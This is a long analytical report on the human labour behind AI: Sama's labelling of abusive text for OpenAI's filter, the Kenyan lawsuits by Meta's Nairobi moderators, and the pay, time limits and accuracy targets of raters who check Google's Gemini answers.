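To keep the labels accurate, OpenAI's staff held regular sessions on difficult cases and added examples to the instructions, and internal auditors relabelled some passages. For each category, the auditors took ten passages that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier rated as probably undesired. Auditing passages at random would have revealed little. Self-harm appeared in 0.09 per cent of randomly chosen passages, so a labeller who never used that label would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

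The team also split its labelled data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used each classifier to score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the passages where the classifier and the label disagreed. If more than 30 per cent of the sampled labels were wrong, people had to reread and relabel every disputed passage.

### What borderline passages do to the filter

In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI whether to label a story as sexual violence. In the story, Batman's sidekick Robin is raped but later begins to respond willingly. The document Perrigo saw does not include an answer from OpenAI.

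An invented example shows why such decisions matter. Of 10,000 passages, 200 are abusive. A classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of these, or 180, and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 9,800, or 98. More than a third of its 278 flags are therefore wrong.

Suppose 100 of the 9,800 passages labelled acceptable are borderline stories, and the classifier flagged 40 of them. If the labellers then decide that all 100 are abusive, the same flags count as 220 correct and only 58 wrong. The classifier also appears to miss more, since it caught 220 of 300 abusive passages, or 73 per cent. If OpenAI retrains it on the new labels and it again catches 90 per cent of abusive passages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable ones, it will make 270 correct flags and 97 wrong ones. Relabelling one type of story and retraining the classifier would therefore add 89 flagged passages to the original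 total.

When labellers disagree, the classifier learns from contradictory examples. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions led to such contradictions. They also warn that settling disagreements by majority vote can override the judgements of people from the groups that the abuse targets. Raters' votes cause the same problem in RLHF.

The filter can also wrongly flag text about some groups more than others. An early version of OpenAI's classifier classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team thinks it may have made a similar mistake with "all immigrants" because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were labelled undesired. About 5 per cent of the training passages were in languages other than English. The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's protections were weaker in Swahili, the first language of one of the men who had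 labelled text for it.

### Was the work underpaid?

Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got about $70 a month extra for working with explicit content, and commission if they met targets for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and that the senior colleagues who checked their labels could make $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax but would not say which jobs paid the most.

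Kenya has no single minimum wage. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which is more than junior labellers earned and slightly more than Sama's lowest figure. But he compared pay after tax with a legal minimum that normally applies before tax, so the real gap was smaller, if there was one. The labellers also earned well above the lowest legal rate. Kenyans.co.ke puts the minimum for general labourers in Nairobi, such as cleaners and messengers, at 15,202 shillings a month under a 2022 order that took effect after the project ended.

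The pay compares less well with living costs. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Update report Kenya Rural Kericho 2023 JUNE* (2023) put a living wage in Kericho, a rural tea-growing area, at $224 a month in June 2022. A junior labeller's salary and explicit-content bonus came to about $240, but the salary alone fell short, and Nairobi is more expensive than the countryside. The coalition also estimated a family's basic expenses at $367 and assumed that more than one income would cover them. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it followed a recognised living-wage formula, but Fairwork (2025) still found gaps on living wages at the firm.

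Workers' pay is most often compared with the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama for each worker. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* also cites documents showing this rate. By Perrigo's figures, workers took home between a ninth and a sixth of it. Sama answered that the fee also covered offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. These are real costs, but they probably don't account for the whole difference. Even if every labeller had earned Sama's top figure of $3.74 and had a personal checker on the same pay, their combined take-home wages would have come to only $7.48 an hour. Nobody outside Sama knows how much of the rest was profit.

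The argument that the workers were underpaid is therefore stronger when their pay is compared with living costs than with the legal minimum wage. The rate OpenAI paid Sama mainly shows that the workers could have been paid more. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal it hadn't known that they received such a small part of its fee, and told Perrigo that pay was Sama's responsibility. OpenAI could have asked what the workers earned, or made a minimum wage a condition of the contract. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it.

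These comparisons don't measure how much extra workers should be paid for reading about child abuse all day. Sama paid them a bonus of about $70 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour.

### Whether people still have to read it

In 2022 synthetic examples could not replace labelled ones. Markov and colleagues scored classifiers on both how much abuse they caught and how often their flags were correct, with 1 as a perfect score. At detecting hate, a classifier trained on public text scored 0.42. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.55, and adding 60,000 labelled passages from customers raised it to 0.84. A much larger quantity of unchecked machine-written text made the classifier worse.

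Language models have since improved, and some newer classifiers work from a written policy, which reduces the need to teach them each rule with thousands of labelled passages. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that works this way, and OpenAI released its own tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, the same year. Developers can then change a rule about borderline stories by rewriting a paragraph of the policy, instead of having workers in Nairobi relabel the stories.

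Someone still has to check whether the model applies the paragraph correctly, and the obvious way is to compare its decisions with those of people who have read the same material. This check takes far fewer passages than training a classifier from scratch. But researchers told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that this labelling would remain necessary because users keep finding new ways to misuse chatbots. Developers publish too little to show how much of this labelling people do now.

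Labellers continued to work with disturbing images after the Sama project ended. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, told AFP in October 2025 that labellers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them to train AI systems.

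## Meta's moderators and annotators in Nairobi, 2019–2026

While one team at Sama labelled abusive text for OpenAI, other employees in Nairobi decided which posts to remove from Facebook. Sama ran Facebook's first moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that the company did most of the platform's moderation for the continent. Sama was moderating posts by 2019 and worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, until 2026, in the later years annotating data for AI.

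When a user reported a post, a moderator reviewed it and chose a label, and Facebook kept the post or took it down. The centre covered eastern and southern Africa, so Sama recruited people from many countries who knew the languages and the local politics. That knowledge also made them more likely to recognise the victims. Hellerstein describes a former university science teacher, whom she calls Wabe, who saw his friends' faces after only a few weeks in the job.

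### Daniel Motaung's complaint

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa to moderate content for Sama. He lost his job after organising a strike in 2019 over pay and conditions, according to the Nairobi Law Monthly. Sama says it dismissed him lawfully. In February 2022 TIME published an investigation into Sama's moderation centre, and Sama responded two days later with a statement called "What TIME got wrong". Motaung's lawyers then sent Meta and Sama a letter with 12 demands, and in May 2022 he sued both companies.

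He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of workers' privacy and dignity. He said he had earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not warned applicants about such material. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* also gives the companies' replies. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta would not comment on the lawsuit, but had said before it took its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

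Much of the case concerns mental health care. Motaung wants Meta to give moderators in Kenya support similar to what it offers in other countries, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. A month after he sued, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, arguing that he could prejudice the case. About 80 non-profit organisations publicly supported him.

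The complaint was awkward for Sama because the firm advertised its benefits to workers. Under its earlier name, Samasource, it said that workers' incomes had risen fourfold after four years and that it wanted them to move on within two. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, asks whether either happened. If most workers left within two years, their income after four came from another employer, and only a comparison with similar people whom Sama had not hired could show how much of the rise was due to Sama.

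### The dismissals of 2023

In January 2023 Sama told its moderators that it was cutting all their jobs, and on 31 March it left the moderation business. Meta gave the work to Majorel, an outsourcing firm now owned by the French group Teleperformance. More than 200 people lost their jobs, according to Nothias, and many of the foreigners among them were left without work permits.

Forty-three moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in March, and the group later grew to about 185. They said that Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and that Majorel had then blacklisted them, according to a Reuters report in The EastAfrican, *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024). They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel replied that it set its own hiring criteria and that these moderators were not the only qualified people in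 the region.

Whether the dismissals were genuine redundancies depends largely on whether Sama or Meta was the employer. Sama no longer did any moderation, so its moderation jobs had disappeared. But Facebook still needed people to review the same kinds of posts, and Majorel was already training them, so if Meta was the employer, it had replaced its staff without abolishing the work.

In May 2023, while the case was under way, more than 150 people who moderated for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed the African Content Moderators Union. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre describes it as Africa's first union for content moderators. Its members later helped to map the continent's outsourcing firms.

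On 2 June Justice Byram Ongaya, of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, granted nearly everything the moderators had asked for, with his orders to apply until the trial. He barred the companies from ending the moderators' contracts and extended any about to expire. He barred Meta from using Majorel or anyone else to moderate the region's posts unless it kept the existing moderators. He also ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care "in place of 'wellness counselling'", and to put the migrants' immigration papers in order.

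These orders helped the moderators less than they seemed to promise. A contributor to Tech Policy Press said that Sama and Meta disobeyed them, though in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, had begun mediating in August, with 21 days to reach a settlement, but the mediation failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. The orders also affected other workers. Majorel's lawyer later told the Court of Appeal that the firm had made more than 200 of its own staff redundant in December 2023 because it could not moderate for Meta.

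### Can a client be sued where its contractor's staff work?

Meta tried to have itself removed from both cases before trial. It argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because one of the two Meta companies is registered in the US state of Delaware and the other in Ireland, and neither, its lawyer said, had a real or virtual presence in Kenya. Meta argued that Kenya's constitution therefore did not bind the companies, so they could not have violated anyone's rights under it. It also said it had never employed the moderators, who had signed contracts with Sama. Sama accepted that it was their employer.

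Mutemi answered that a company can do business in a country without having an office there. She said that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya and earns money from them, and that Meta pays the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian decision that the American games company Valve was carrying on business in Australia because it had many customers there and earned significant revenue from them. On employment, she relied on an earlier Kenyan judgment, which she read as meaning that a company is liable when outsourced work it assigns and supervises harms someone.

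The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals on 20 September 2024 (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024). The three judges held that whether Meta operates in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether Meta employed the moderators are questions of fact, which a court can settle only after hearing evidence. Meta had filed no sworn statement to support either of its applications to have the lower court throw out the cases. The judges added that courts should strike out only plainly hopeless claims, and that these claims did not meet that standard. They did not adopt Mutemi's view of digital business or of outsourcing.

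Meta therefore has to defend itself at a trial in Kenya. This helps the moderators, because a worker in Nairobi could hardly afford to pursue the company in California or Dublin. But the ruling does not make a client liable for how its contractor treats staff, and Meta may still win on that point.

A second judgment from the same day went against the moderators. In his June 2023 ruling, Ongaya had called Meta their "primary or principal" employer and Sama merely its agent. He based this on who controlled the work. Meta owned the digital workspace, set the moderation rules, supervised the moderators with its own software, and calculated and provided their pay based on what that software measured. Sama recruited and trained the moderators, provided the building they worked in and otherwise acted as a personnel department. None of the companies had produced the outsourcing contract, which might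 have shown a different division of duties.

The companies objected that Ongaya had decided the central question of the case before the trial, relying on disputed written statements. Majorel's lawyer also argued that there was no need to infer a hidden employer when Sama openly accepted the role. The appeal judges agreed with the first objection in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024). They wrote that the evidence is incomplete at that stage and nobody has cross-examined the witnesses, so a judge should ask only whether there is a serious case and what harm might be done before the trial. They set Ongaya's orders aside, as The Citizen reported in *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

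Nothias writes that a judge held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer" but leaves out this second judgment. Since September 2024 that finding no longer decides whether Meta was the employer, though the trial judge could reach it again on full evidence. If a court adopted Ongaya's test, it would apply far beyond Facebook. Many companies in this trade give an outsourcing firm's staff the software, instructions and quality targets, and their contracts with the firm would no longer protect them from claims by those staff. Companies might respond by hiring moderators directly and treating them better, or by moving the work to a country whose courts are more likely to side with them.

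Kenya Law's text dates the appeal ruling to 20 September 2024, though some press reports date it to early 2026. Nothias reviewed the litigation in a talk in March 2026 and lists no later appeal ruling. He describes both labour cases as ongoing and free to go to trial. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the question of Meta's responsibility was still open in November 2026.

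The moderators' claims for damages have grown. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former moderators sued Meta and Samasource for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. The moderators in the 2023 case asked for 1 million shillings each, according to Majorel's lawyer.

Meta also faces a case in Kenya about the effects of too little moderation. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. A group of men shot dead one petitioner's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The petitioners' demands include that Meta employ enough moderators with the right languages and local knowledge. Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's objection to its jurisdiction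 in April 2025. The case was due to return there on 12 November 2026, according to Gathimba (2026) in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. She argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

### How workers got hold of their contracts

Many workers in this trade had never received a copy of their contract, which they would need to prove what their employer had promised. Five of them used European law to request a copy. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), written with members of the moderators' union, describes the results.

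The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. It applies to organisations established in the EU even when the person lives elsewhere. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama had an office in the Netherlands, so the researchers argued that both firms had to answer requests from former staff in Africa. Both firms first replied that Kenyan law applied instead, but then handed over at least some documents. This shows that the argument can put pressure on firms, but not that a court would accept it.

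Three workers in Kenya sent data requests to Teleperformance, and two in Nigeria sent them to Sama. They first listed the data they knew their employer had collected, and a data protection officer helped them draft the requests. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Each worker sent up to three follow-up letters, but only one worker got anything more by doing so.

Teleperformance made it difficult for workers to request their data. Its online form did not let them request access and a portable copy at the same time, it sent messages from an address that did not accept replies, and it sent one worker a broken link. All three workers got a link to their payslips, but two no longer had a password for the site, and the third could log in but not download anything. The firm also told one worker that it deletes much of the data it holds after 12 or 20 months, including appraisals,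 attendance records and camera footage.

| Worker | Employer | Main documents returned | Job title | Monthly salary (Kenyan shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | Swahili customer service representative | 30,000 |
| 2 | Teleperformance | No contract, only a data form and a general policy on keeping records | Moderator, by the worker's own account | Unknown |
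| 3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | Customer service representative | 36,000 |
| 4 | Sama | Contract and NDA, with gaps | Content moderator | 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance |
| 5 | Sama | Contract, NDA and a description of the work | Content moderator | 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance |

Sama returned much more, in four folders covering records from the job application to the background checks, but one worker's file lacked payslips, a performance rating and a page of the non-disclosure agreement. The missing page contained 8 of the agreement's 17 clauses, and Sama sent it only after a second request.

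The four sets of papers were vague or misleading about the workers' tasks. Worker 1's title was customer service representative, and they heard during hiring that the job was translation, but it was moderation and training new colleagues. Sama used "content moderator" in its offer letter and contract extension but not in the main contract, and its description of the work never used the phrase "content moderation". Staff were to "assist our community" and handle "reports of potentially abusive content", and the papers did not warn them about violence or the risk to their health. Tighanimine and colleagues fear that a misleading job title could deprive a worker of protections meant for moderators, such as trauma counselling or extra breaks.

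Teleperformance's papers set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed managers to add more. Sama's papers set 45 hours, plus any other time that "may be necessary", without extra pay. The workers said they sometimes had to stay until every post in the queue was done, after the last bus had gone.

The Sama salary and allowance, spread over those hours, come to about 300 shillings an hour, and the two Teleperformance salaries come to between 145 and 185. The salaries may date from different years, so the gap between the firms is only approximate. Sama paid its moderators considerably more than a junior labeller's basic salary on the OpenAI project, which was 21,000 shillings a month. Both firms also offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Some workers said they had met their targets but received no bonus.

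These conditions can affect the labels as well as the moderators. Moderators described having to choose between speed and accuracy, and a wrong label counted against them. They never saw their scores or learned how the firm calculated them. A moderator in that position has good reason to pick the label a checker is most likely to accept, even when the post is difficult. Software trained on those labels then learns to reproduce what moderators expected their checkers to want.

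Contracts were short. One of the Teleperformance workers had a three-month contract, and another had a one-year contract with a six-month probation. Sama's contracts began at a year, but one worker's was later renewed for one week and then for three months. Tighanimine and colleagues take the one-week renewal as a signal that workers were disposable. If it fell in early 2023, it may have been short only because Sama was closing its moderation business.

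Sama's non-disclosure agreement covered trade secrets as well as information about employees and the company's general operations, which could include a worker's own hours and targets. It lasted for five years after the job ended, and it allowed Sama to claim money from a former worker and ask a court to silence them. Moderators could not easily tell whether comparing conditions with colleagues or talking to a union organiser would breach it. In the 2023 lawsuit, the moderators asked the court to declare their secrecy agreements invalid.

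Kauna Malgwi, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, also asked Facebook for her data. The reply indicated that Sama had given Facebook information about her, according to a Rest of World report cited by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The reply is relevant to the dispute over who employed the moderators. It suggests that Meta knew more about them individually than a distant customer would, although holding a worker's data is not the same as directing her work.

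Five people who had already spoken publicly about their jobs cannot represent everyone at two large firms, and Tighanimine and colleagues present their work as a test of the method. The documents are stronger evidence than one might expect from so small a sample, because the employers wrote them and phrases such as "may be necessary" read like standard terms. The accounts of unpaid bonuses and late nights are the workers' own testimony, and a larger group might describe these conditions differently.

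Fairwork, which scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, has assessed Sama more broadly, with the firm's cooperation. At first Sama met none of the thresholds. It then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies, which raised its score to 5 out of 10 in 2023, but the score fell to 3 in the 2024/25 assessment. Sama had promised Fairwork to make one-year contracts the default, or to match them to the length of a project where possible. Under the second option, a contract could last only as long as the client wanted the project to continue. Sama's general response to its critics, quoted by Tech-ish, is that its teams had living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners.

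### What the medical evidence can establish

When Judge Ongaya ruled in June 2023 that moderation was "inherently hazardous", he had very little medical evidence. The moderators had filed a letter from a psychiatrist, Dr Kigamwa, confirming that one of them had insomnia associated with her work. Sama's lawyer said that this was the only medical report in the case. Ongaya also reasoned that Sama had acknowledged the danger by employing counsellors and offering a year of support to the people it dismissed. This shows that Sama knew of a risk, but not whether any particular moderator was ill, or why.

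In 2024 the moderators' side submitted to the court diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and anxiety in more than 140 former moderators. PTSD is a lasting reaction to frightening or horrifying events, with symptoms such as flashbacks and nightmares. A short item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), describes the alleged PTSD as severe.

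About 185 moderators were suing over the dismissals. If all the people diagnosed were in that group, at least three in four of its members were ill. A few vulnerable people taking the wrong job would not easily explain so high a share.

The three-in-four rate may not hold for all Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. People who have suffered are more likely to sue, and those who coped well may have moved on to another job and never called a lawyer. If 500 people had done the work over the years and only these 140 had fallen ill, the rate would be 28 per cent, which would still be alarming. People who are claiming damages also have a reason to report their symptoms fully, and an examiner who knows what the case is about may expect to find them, though this does not mean that the diagnoses are false.

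The cause of the illness is harder to establish. The moderators had watched killings and abuse at work. Many had also lost their jobs, and migrants among them had lost their right to stay in Kenya or feared that they would. Some came from countries at war and may have been traumatised before they started moderating. A psychiatrist can diagnose PTSD in such a person without being able to tell how much each of these causes contributed.

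A comparison group would help show whether moderation work caused the moderators' PTSD. Sama also employed annotators in Nairobi, more than a thousand of whom lost their jobs in 2026. If researchers examined those who had labelled harmless images and found much less PTSD, neither unemployment nor working at Sama could explain the moderators' condition. If they found nearly as much, Meta would have a better defence. Examining new moderators before their first shift and again a year later would be better still, because it would show who was already ill.

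The same approach could show which protections work. A firm could blur images or show them in grey for some teams, shorten the time that others spend on violent posts, and compare everyone's symptoms and accuracy after six months. It would need to measure accuracy because a moderator who cannot see a wound properly may need to look at it for longer. The firm should test counselling too. Ongaya evidently thought that "wellness counselling" was a poor substitute for treatment, and the people who labelled text for OpenAI had said much the same about Sama's sessions. Ongaya's order for psychiatric care ceased to have effect in September 2024, along with the rest of his orders.

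In 2020, without waiting for such evidence, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit over psychological harm to moderators in the United States. It therefore knew, three years before the dismissals in Kenya, how much claims of this kind could cost. The settlement left the medical question undecided, so it does not show that the work harmed moderators in Nairobi.

### Footage from smart glasses and the end of Sama

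Sama gave up moderation in 2023 but kept its other work for Meta. Its staff in Nairobi labelled data used to train AI systems, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Some of the data came from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a built-in camera. Shopifreaks reports allegations that workers had to view private footage, including videos people had filmed of themselves in bathrooms and during sex.

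Labelling of this kind harms different people than moderation does. Facebook users choose to share their posts, but someone who wears the glasses at home may not know that a stranger in Nairobi will see the recording. Anyone else in the room has even less choice. A broad NDA makes it risky for annotators to tell anyone outside the company that they are receiving such footage.

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 after the allegations, then ended the contract. Sama tried to keep the business but failed. On 16 April it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks says the workers had six days' notice. Sama said it was following Kenya's redundancy law. Its country head, Annepeace Alwala, told TechCabal that "client programmes evolve" and that supporting employees was the immediate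 priority.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the allegations contributed to Meta's decision. If they did, annotators lost their jobs because of footage that Meta had sent them and they had not chosen to see. Other clients might conclude that dropping a supplier after a scandal is safer than fixing how they send it data. Workers who know they could lose their jobs this way have another reason not to speak out.

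By then Meta's moderation had also moved again, reportedly to Accra, Ghana, through Teleperformance, according to Tech-ish. Tech-ish asked whether the annotation work would now go to another country, another supplier or automation, which Meta was also using for more of its moderation.

Sama said in April that it would keep working for its other customers. Tighanimine and colleagues name Microsoft, Walmart, NASA and Siemens among the firm's clients over the years. Time (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was going into liquidation, and linked this to the lawsuits. Former moderators had been suing the firm for more than four years. The loss of a contract that had provided work for more than a thousand people probably contributed too.

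The liquidation makes it more urgent to settle who employed the moderators. A liquidator sells a company's assets and divides the proceeds among its creditors, so moderators who win against Sama may recover only a small part of their damages. The different company names in Sama's paperwork could also complicate their claims. Of two people who had worked at the same site, one had an NDA from Samasource Kenya Limited and the other from Samasource Kenya Private Limited, while the defendant is Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited.

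Meta can afford to pay, but if the court finds that Sama alone employed the moderators, they could win their case and still collect almost nothing. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab, an African organisation that campaigns for accountability in the technology sector, responded that month by calling for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present system leaves workers to pursue claims against a contractor while the company that benefits from their work takes no responsibility.

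## The raters who check Google's Gemini answers

Google also buys AI work from outsourcing firms, and many of the people who do it live in the United States. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, pays raters there to judge and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, joined in May 2023 as one of the first 25 "super raters" (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, then turned to staffing agencies for more. In January 2025 about 1,800 people did this work.

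Raters have one of two grades, generalist rater or super rater. Both do much the same job, but super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. Google doesn't publish the number of AI workers it uses, but Shannon Wait, an organiser for the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), estimates that it may be as many as 12,000, across seven to ten contractors.

### One answer, from prompt to review

Hayes Hightower Cooper worked on a question about whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli is the better Indian cricketer. Gemini first chose Sharma for his batting average, then Kohli for the matches he had won. Cooper described the job in *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2024).

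A rater who gets such an answer has to look up the figures and decide whether they support the conclusion. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English, alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources when she worked on Gemini. The rater then scores several qualities separately, so the cricket answer could score well on grammar but badly on accuracy. Cooper's list included grammar, clarity and sensitivity. Another GlobalLogic rater listed factual accuracy, tone, grammar, punctuation and relevance in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union within the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity.

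In some tasks, raters also rewrite the answer, as Levario often did. Here, a better answer might explain that the choice depends on whether you care more about averages or wins.

Raters sometimes disagreed about the best wording, for instance when a user asked why Asia's rapidly ageing population is a bad thing. Other people then had the final say, and Harbin complained that these people weren't ethicists. GlobalLogic's raters also include editors, or reviewers, and "pod leads".

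A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97 per cent accuracy, judged against written guidance that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. That is a strange target for subjective questions, given that OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. If accuracy means giving the same score as a reviewer, raters can hardly reach 97 per cent on such questions unless they learn to guess what the reviewer will think, as the moderators in Nairobi had reason to do.

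### Five minutes a task

A rater at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing agencies, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, had five minutes for each task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge". Some raters worked much faster. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, told The Christian Science Monitor that she completed 12,000 queries in four days with a team of four. If the four split the queries equally and worked eight-hour days, each had about 38 seconds per query, too little time to look anything up.

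In 2023, some raters of Bard, as Google then called Gemini, already had as little as three minutes for an answer, and their instructions said that no "rigorous fact check" was needed, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. They worked for two other contractors, Appen and Accenture. Competition between contractors adds to the pressure. Another Digitive worker recalled that the man in charge of Google's rating projects told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm didn't have the project yet.

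Raters can also lose money by being careful. One rater at Telus, which also supplies raters to Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task might allow five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, and that spending ten minutes on it still earned only five minutes' pay. Telus raters in the study earned about $14 an hour, so a rater who took twice the allotted time would earn $7 an hour, slightly less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

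Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and move on after five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini's answer gives 1932 as the wrong opening date for a bridge, Gemini may well give the rater the same date, and the rater will mark the error as correct. The score then measures Gemini's consistency instead of its accuracy. AWU-CWA and TechEquity worry about "model collapse", the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on AI-written text, but the shortcut Lauzon described would make the ratings less reliable even if Google never trained on them.

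### Rating what you don't understand

Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip a specialised answer if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. It then told them to rate the parts they understood. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported one contractor's objection that skipping had been a way to get the answer to somebody better qualified. Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy.

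An example from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's study suggests how hard this can be. A rater in Arkansas received an answer recommending ginkgo, a herbal supplement, to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The rater called the claim completely false and feared that such answers would delay proper treatment. The fear is reasonable, but "completely false" is too strong, because a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology found that ginkgo extract probably helps, on evidence limited to hospital patients with schizophrenia. A neurologist might have marked the answer as overconfident, while a layperson with five minutes could easily mark it as either true or false.

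GlobalLogic recruited super raters for their degrees, so it had people with relevant training. But a worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that an employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology and then given them the same work as everyone else, apart from one task. Sending medical answers to the biologists would have taken some time and organisation, but probably wouldn't have required higher wages.

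### Measuring a system and training it

Google told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help to measure how well its systems work. To measure a model, a developer counts the scores without changing the model's parameters. Developers can also use such judgements for training, as OpenAI did when it used raters' work to adjust InstructGPT's parameters.

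Suppose Google tests a new version of Gemini by showing raters 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the new version and one from the old. The raters prefer the new version's answer in 540 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in only about one in 80 such tests, so Google releases the new version. Together, the ratings decide which model the public gets, even though they change none of its parameters and any single rater could have chosen differently without affecting the result.

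Random mistakes do limited harm here. If one rating in five is random, a true preference of 55 per cent is measured as 54. Mistakes that raters share are much worse. For example, 200 of the 1,000 questions might be medical, and the new version might write more smoothly about medicine but get more of it wrong. Raters who can't check the content might prefer it on 140 of those 200 questions, while doctors would have preferred it on 60. If the other 800 questions split evenly, the raters give the new version 540 wins and the doctors would have given it 460, so the ratings pick the wrong model.

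Google could avoid this if raters recorded which parts they had judged. The 200 medical answers would then count towards style but not accuracy. Without such a record, users can get worse medical answers even if, as Google says, ratings only measure Gemini. Training on the raters' choices would also teach the model to write smoothly about medicine whether or not it was right.

About 16,000 contract raters score Google's search results, and Google uses the data both to test its search rankings and to train them, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Kirn Gill II, who does this work for Telus, sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by page quality and how well they meet the user's needs.

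GlobalLogic's staff also do some training work. Fraizer reports that Levario wrote detailed instructions used to train Google's products, and his colleague Rachael Sawyer helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material. Google's statement may still be accurate, because it concerned ratings and allowed for indirect effects. Outsiders can't tell which of the raters' tasks are used in training.

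### Pay depends on the contract

In April 2025 the raters published their demands, along with results from their own survey, in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. Generalist raters who had never been promoted earned $16.00 to $19.57 an hour, averaging $17.47. Super raters earned $20 to $30 but averaged $21.85, so most must have been near the bottom of that range. Some super raters who joined in 2023 had started on $28 to $32, so GlobalLogic's later recruits often got considerably less for the same job.

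A full-time generalist paid the average rate would make about $36,000 a year, and a super rater about $45,000. These estimates fit the $41,000 figure that The Christian Science Monitor got from 11 workers a year earlier. The Monitor put a Google programmer's pay at $120,000 or more.

Fraizer reports that agency staff made about two thirds of what their colleagues did, after the agency took its cut. This could be true of super raters, some of whom earned $20 and others $30. But if the union's figures are right, it can't be true of generalists, whose lowest rate was more than four fifths of their highest. The letter also suggests that the agencies may have coordinated wages illegally, since they mostly paid the same. But agencies that supply the same client may offer similar wages because the client pays them similar fees.

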